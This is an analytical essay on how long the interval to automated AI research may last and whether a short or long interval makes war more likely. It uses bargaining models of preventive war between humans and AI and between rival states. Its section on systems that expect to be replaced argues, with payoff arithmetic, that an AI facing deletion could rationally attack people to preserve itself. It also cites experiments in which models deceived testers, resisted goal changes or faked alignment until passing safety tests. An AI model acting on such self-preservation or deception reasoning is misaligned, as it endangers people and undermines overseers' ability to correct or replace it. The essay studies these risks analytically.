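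In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading AI researchers from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at developing AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models and internal data, but they may also be biased because optimism about AI is normal and financially rewarded where they work.

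Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use, out of public view. METR's trend, which depends on unreleased models, suggests that this was already happening a year later. Withholding these systems may also make academics and outside forecasters slower to update than insiders, because they have less evidence.

People who expect a short interval and people who don't can cite the same experiments. The futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). A sceptic can say that agents given thousands of dollars of chip time came up with nothing new, and that even a tenfold gain for researchers has only doubled the pace. Someone who expects an explosion can answer that the pace doubled before AI had any original ideas, so there is much more to gain once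 it does. Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic also put the human share of decisions about research direction in single digits, whereas OpenAI wrote three months later that people still set its research priorities. The two companies may be counting different decisions.

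Whether the interval has begun therefore depends on which milestone marks its start. An AI passes the test for an automated coder if a company would rather lose its software engineers than lose the AI. A company whose staff really work ten times as fast with AI might already make that choice. No public result comes close to meeting the test for a superhuman AI researcher.

### What would measure the speed-up directly

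It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research because nobody can observe how fast people would have progressed without it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen kinds of data that companies, governments and independent groups could collect. Most track how far automation has gone or how well people can still oversee it, though a few would help measure the speed-up itself.

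A randomised trial would come closest to measuring how much AI speeds up research. A company would randomly assign comparable research tasks to people working with AI or people working without it, then compare how long they took and how good the results were. This would supply the missing comparison with work done without AI, but only for the tasks in the trial. Estimating the overall speed-up would still require something like Cotra's calculation, in which limited chips and a shrinking supply of easy ideas turn a large gain for researchers into a smaller gain in progress.

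If analysts knew how many researchers a company employed and how it divided its chips between experiments, training and running agents, they could estimate how fast it should have progressed without AI. If progress doubled, and growth in staff and chips would have made it 20% faster anyway, AI would account for a factor of 1.67. If staff and chips would have made it 50% faster, AI would account for a factor of only 1.33. The share of research spending that goes to machines instead of people would show whether AI was replacing labour, but not whether the replacement worked.

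Chan and colleagues consider headcount and computing power fairly easy to track, and suggest that companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence. They also consider staff surveys relatively simple, despite the doubts about them. Trials take much more effort and will probably get harder to run, because a researcher who has come to rely on a dozen agents may not agree to spend a month without them, and may have lost some of the skills needed for a fair comparison. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure as they improved.

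## Whether a short or a long interval makes conflict more likely

People need a reason to fight over AI as well as the time to do it. Whether they would start a war depends partly on how they expect the balance of power to change, and the length of the interval affects those expectations too.

Political scientists call an attack preventive when the attacker fights now because it expects to be weaker later. De Garis's Terrans reason this way when they plan to strike before artilects exist. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how such an attack can be rational even though both sides know that fighting destroys things they could have shared. Some peaceful division would leave both better off, but the side that is getting stronger can't commit to keeping it. In a few years that side will be able to demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to its promise.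 The weakening side knows this, and may do better by fighting while it still has a good chance of winning.

In Fearon's account, the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army for this reason. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Russia could have promised not to push harder, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

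The same reasoning could lead people to attack machines that don't want to kill anyone. People would only need to expect that in ten years AI systems would be taking most of the world's resources for themselves and making most of its decisions, and that nobody would be able to refuse them.

### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers shows the exact condition for war. In each of two periods, humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's resources for that period. If they fight in the first period, the winner gets both periods' prizes, and each side loses c from the fighting. Humans would win a fight with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second.

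Humans who fight now can expect 2p₁ − c. If they wait, the AI can let them have the whole first prize. In the second period it could get 1 − p₂ − c by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. The most it can credibly leave for humans is therefore p₂ + c. No bargain prevents war if

2p₁ − c > 1 + p₂ + c

or, rearranged,

2p₁ − p₂ > 1 + 2c

With p₁ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.2. If the humans' chance of winning falls to 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.7 and the humans attack. If it falls only to 0.7, the left-hand side is 1.1 and a bargain can hold. The two sides are equal when the chance falls to 0.6.

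When p₂ is 0.1, humans expect 1.7 from fighting and the AI expects 0.1. Both would do better under a deal that gave humans 1.8 and the AI 0.2, but the AI would have to accept 0.2 in the second period, when it could get 0.8 by fighting.

This condition assumes that the AI is as generous as it can credibly be. In Fearon's own model, the rising side makes all the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, which here is p₂ − c in the second period. That makes peace harder to keep:

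| Humans' chance in the second period | Humans' gain from fighting now | From peace, if the AI gives all it credibly can | From peace, if the AI drives a hard bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Peace can last after a fall to 0.7 only if humans trust the AI to be generous later, because they attack if they expect it to drive a hard bargain.

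Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out the general rule. War becomes unavoidable when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one of his versions, the sides go on bargaining indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of everything they are fighting over. If they are patient enough, they fight whenever the shift in the chance of victory, Δ, satisfies

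Δ(1 − d) > d

A war that destroys a tenth of everything becomes worthwhile after a shift of about 11 percentage points, and one that destroys a fifth becomes worthwhile after a shift of 25 points. If war destroys half of everything, no shift is large enough to make it worthwhile. A more destructive war is therefore less likely to start, at least between opponents who calculate this way.

### Why the speed of the shift matters

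In the two-period example, a faster shift strengthens the motive to attack because more power changes hands before the sides can bargain again. This suggests that a long interval is safer. An AI that reduced the humans' chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1 in four equal steps would lower it by only 20 percentage points at a time, which is below Powell's threshold if war destroys a fifth of everything.

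But people can look more than one step ahead. Krainin (2015) found that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. Suppose that humans and AI are disputing control of the next 100 years, each worth 1, and that the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over an interval of T years. Even if the AI gives humans everything during the interval, no bargain prevents war if the cost to each side is below

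(80 − 0.9T)/2

That is 39.6 years' worth of the prize for an interval of one year, 37.8 for five years and 35.5 for ten. The length of the interval makes little difference because a few years of strength are short compared with a century of weakness. A longer interval mainly lets people delay the attack, since they lose nothing by waiting until shortly before the balance of power turns against them.

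A rapid shift in power leaves the weakening side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation, as the political scientist Jack Levy observes in a passage quoted in Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Levy adds that leaders take the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will go. Both effects make a military response more likely when the shift is fast. However, a very fast shift may be over before the weakening side has noticed it, decided what to do and prepared an attack.

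This table illustrates how the two effects combine. The second column is a guess at how often the sides would fail to find a settlement that holds. The third and fourth columns give the chance of being ready to attack in time. The third is for a new movement, using the earlier assumptions about recognition and organising, and the fourth is for a state that needs between six months and two and a half years to get ready.

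| Interval | No settlement holds | Movement ready | State ready | War begun by a movement | War begun by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 years | 70% | 11% | 100% | 8% | 70% |
| 10 years | 40% | 89% | 100% | 36% | 40% |
| 20 years | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

As the interval lengthens, the chance of war rises and then falls. Among these four intervals, it is highest at ten years for a war begun by a movement and at five years for a war begun by a state. The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, since they assume that anyone who is ready and has no settlement will attack. The rise and fall depends only on readiness growing with time while settlements become easier to reach. If settlements did not become easier to reach, a longer interval would be more dangerous.

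### War between humans and AI

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this theory to AI that is roughly as powerful as people and has goals that conflict with theirs. He leaves out much weaker systems, which people could control, and much stronger ones, which would have almost no need to bargain with people. The war he worries about could therefore happen only during the interval, after AI becomes a serious opponent and before it becomes unbeatable.

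A longer interval means more years in which war could break out. If the chance of war were 3% in each year, the total chance would be 14% over five years and 26% over ten. A one-year interval would be as dangerous as a ten-year one only if the chance of war in that single year were 26%.

Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift quickly because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help to improve AI. Sudden jumps worry him most, because opponents may be able to adjust their bargain during a smooth shift but have no chance to during a jump. Powell's analysis suggests that small jumps would not be enough to cause conflict, because the jump must outweigh the losses from fighting.

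Some of the obvious compromises would shift power. If people allowed an AI to improve itself a little, it would be in a better position to demand more, as would people if the AI accepted an off-switch. Goldstein compares this to Israel's dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had the advantage in the next war.

Humans and AI might also disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects to get 48% of the original total by fighting, so a peaceful division could give both at least that much. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56%, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. There has never been a war of this kind to learn from, test scores cannot be converted into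 a chance of victory, and many people might refuse to believe that a machine could resist them at all.

A short interval makes this problem worse because measurements go out of date faster. A year-old test understates current capability by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every two years, and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every three months. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time.

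A war between humans and AI might be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities because both sides have them. An AI may have neither, and the data centres it runs on may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry in advance, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about a border. Conventions that limit war take a long time to establish, even among people who already understand one another, so they would be unlikely to develop in a short interval. But by Powell's reasoning, the prospect of an unlimited war should make both sides more reluctant to start one.

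His most direct remedy is to cap how fast AI capabilities grow and to stop AI systems from improving AI systems. People would then have less reason to strike now, because they wouldn't expect to be much weaker next year. But someone must enforce the cap, and an AI that wanted to improve itself would see the enforcement as a reason to fight.

### Systems that expect to be replaced

Humans probably won't face a single AI throughout the interval. Companies replace their models every few months, so an early system with goals of its own might expect to lose power to its successor as well as to people. In that case, the AI would be the side with a motive to strike early.

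*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) traces this motive to property law. An AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company does better to replace it. Replacement would stop the first system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, so the system's opponents could include everyone, even people who gained nothing from the decision to replace it. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that earlier writers neglected the possibility that an AI would attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

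Return to the example with two prizes and a cost of 0.1, but suppose that the AI expects its owner to delete it after the first period. If it gets nothing by cooperating, attacking pays whenever

2p − 0.1 > 0

where p is its chance of winning. A chance of just over 5% is enough. If it could count on a payment worth 0.5 for cooperating, it would need a chance above 30%, and for a payment worth 1 it would need more than 55%. Under present law it can't count on any payment, because it can't own property or enforce a contract.

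This applies only to systems that care about what happens after they are deleted, and it's unclear how many do. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived testers or resisted changes to their goals. In one, a version of Claude reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its safety tests, but Anthropic had deliberately made that version misaligned. The experiments are evidence that models can reason this way, but weaker evidence that they usually will.

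A short interval has mixed effects on the likelihood of conflict. If a new generation arrives every three months, each system has little time to gather resources before it is replaced, so few may reach even a 5% chance of success. But more systems also face replacement each year, and each is more capable than the one before. A company that replaces its systems at a steady rate might therefore replace ten safely and still face conflict with the eleventh.

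Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They reject the more obvious idea of a right not to be shut down, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and because any benefit to the AI would be a loss to its owner. Trade can benefit both sides. People might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and with each further deal both sides would have more to lose from a war.

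The value of peaceful trade depends on how long it will last. Suppose each side gets 5 for a successful surprise attack, 3 if both stay peaceful, 1 if both attack, and 0 if it is attacked while peaceful. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now let trade add 1 to each side's payoff for every year of peace. If the interval lasts one year, peace is worth only 4, so attacking is still the better choice. Peace is worth 8 if the interval lasts five years and 13 if it lasts ten, both more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

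Even with trade, the example has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack, because each side's best response to an expected attack is to attack. Once only two years of useful trade remain, peace is also worth no more than a surprise attack. Both sides should expect trouble around then, so each has a reason to attack slightly before the other. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade could last much longer than most people think. An AI that is better than people at everything may still pay them to do some tasks if its own time is more valuable elsewhere. Trade could then continue, perhaps long after superintelligence arrives, but only while people are worth the resources they use.

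Fearon raises a harder problem with a story about two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He argues that repeated dealings can't solve this, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids the problem only if trade is so valuable that neither side wants to shoot, even when it could do so safely. That seems possible early in a long interval, but in a one-year interval few legislatures would even have passed the law granting AIs rights. Salib and Goldstein describe coordinated legal change as slow and costly, so the rights would have to exist before the systems that need them.

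### Rival governments

Fearon's argument was written for states, which already have armies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies it to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war just before one state succeeds. The essay calls this war pre-emptive, but Levy would count most of it as preventive. He uses "pre-emptive" for states that do not want war but feel they have no choice, and "preventive" for states that want a war soon in order to avoid a worse one later. He notes that even a limited shift in power can trigger a preventive attack, and that the attacker sometimes tries to provoke its rival into moving first, as in 1914, when German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise before they did.

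History supports this fear less than the theory might suggest. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Randall Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, replies that power shifts have only sometimes led to war and that no democracy has ever started a preventive one. Democracies have preferred to accommodate a rising rival, form alliances or build up their own strength. That would be reassuring about the United States, though not about China. But Goldstein mentions that Israel, a democracy, bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb. The raid was not a war, but it is a close precedent for an attack on a data centre because its target was a single building full of dangerous technology.

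Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and that no state would try if it knew this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

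Under the bargaining model, the threat of sabotage keeps the peace if sabotage can reliably stop power from shifting, because no state then has to fear being much weaker next year. If sabotage is unreliable, it becomes the first move in a preventive war. Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubt that it is reliable enough, because a rival can't easily see how close a project is to success or be confident that an attack would stop it.

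How reliable sabotage has to be depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a leading state is six months from a decisive strategic advantage, and each act of sabotage sets it back by three months. A rival that can attack every two months can hold it back indefinitely. A rival that needs four months to prepare each attack can attack only twice before the leader finishes, after twelve months instead of six. Each attack also causes a shorter delay as AI speeds up research. If research runs ten times as fast, repeating three months of work takes only nine days. Sabotage might therefore work for most of a ten-year interval and stop working near the end, and both states would know beforehand that it was about to fail.

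A long interval is also dangerous for rivals who rely on deterrence. Powell describes states that go to war because continually guarding against a threat costs more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose watching and deterring a rival's AI projects costs 1% of national output a year, and destroying them would cost 8%. Deterrence is then cheaper than attacking if the interval lasts five years, but more expensive if it lasts ten. A state that knew the interval would be long would have this motive to attack from the beginning.

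Haste can also lead leaders to make worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis and later judged that the American government would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if it had been forced to choose within 24 hours. An interval of one year might contain several such crises, with officials relying on AI systems they had used for only a few weeks. Leaders in a hurry could start a war that was in nobody's interest, whereas a preventive attack is at least a deliberate choice.

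### Agreements that have to come early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some solutions are possible only before an intelligence explosion, such as agreements to share power afterwards and reforms to slow-moving institutions. They expect aligned superintelligence to help with many other problems.

The bargaining model suggests why an agreement to share power would be easier to reach early on. Suppose two states have an equal chance of winning a contest for AI dominance worth 1, and the contest would cost each of them 0.1. Each expects 0.4 from competing, so both would accept an equal split. Once one state clearly has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.8 and will refuse half. The opportunity for an equal split ends when the leader becomes obvious, which could happen years before superintelligence exists. A long interval doesn't preserve that opportunity if one state is far ahead throughout.

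An early agreement must also hold after one side no longer needs it. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. European powers used to do something similar when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. A state that depended on other countries' factories would find it harder to break an agreement with them. However, an arrangement limited to democracies would not reassure China, which could see the group as a larger and more dangerous rival.

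The measures take time. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, governments would have to prepare much faster, or AGI might arrive before they are ready.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted developers to be able to slow down, which nobody could yet do in a way that rivals could verify.

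Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes possible legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

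David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The charge is somewhat plausible for compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but less so for the wait, which would delay only the leading companies because only they build models much stronger than any before. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Claims Journal reported that in November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers, including Anthropic, to block further development of the most advanced models.

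The total delay would depend mainly on how many times companies had to wait. The table shows the most time that waits of 60 to 90 days could add, because it was calculated as if nothing useful happens during a wait.

| Interval without waits | With one wait | With four waits | With ten waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.0 years | 2.6 to 3.5 years |
| 5 years | 5.2 years | 5.7 to 6.0 years | 6.6 to 7.5 years |
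| 10 years | 10.2 years | 10.7 to 11.0 years | 11.6 to 12.5 years |

A single wait makes little difference unless the interval is very short. Ten waits could roughly triple a one-year interval but would lengthen a ten-year interval by less than a quarter. If the rule applied to every round of improvement, it would set a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem implies that progress could then never become infinite in a finite time.

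The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep doing research with their older models. If each new model doubles the pace of research, work during the wait continues at half the new model's pace, so a wait of 60 to 90 days delays progress by only 30 to 45 days. Ten waits would then lengthen one year to about two. The delay is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement, which is sensible because those models most need testing.

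A company could also avoid the rule by taking smaller steps. Six successive improvements of 12% nearly double a model's capability, yet none of the six models might count as "much stronger" than the last. Ord lists other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase each month, which would also cover small steps. But such a limit would require a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

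One wait would be long enough for a serious outside assessment, since it is about as long as the eleven weeks that METR spent inside Anthropic in 2026, but it would be too short to negotiate a treaty. If a treaty takes a year to negotiate, governments would need the combined time of at least four to six waits, even if companies made no progress during any of them. In a one-year interval, the waits might therefore give governments their only chance to reach an agreement. Over five or ten years, governments would have enough time without the waits, which would help mostly by giving them reliable information at each step.

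Extra time would also be available to people who wanted a fight. Under the earlier assumptions about recognition and organising, a new movement has an 11% chance of being ready to fight within a five-year interval, and ten full waits would raise that to between 35% and 50%. The chance would stay below 1% in a one-year interval, and it is already 89% in a ten-year interval without the waits. Slowing down is therefore most likely to give movements time to go to war with each other when the interval would otherwise last around five years. To justify that risk, the extra time must also reduce the danger from AI or make a settlement more likely.

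The wait also affects rivalry between states. If only American companies waited, a competitor six months behind could catch up after two or three full waits. A smaller American lead would be less likely to become decisive, which might calm the rival. But the United States would then expect to weaken relative to its rival, giving it the motive for a preventive attack that the rival had before. A wait that both countries observed would avoid this, provided each could check that the other was complying. The employees' letter asked for tools to make such pacing possible, and without them Amodei's 60 to 90 days would do much less for peace.
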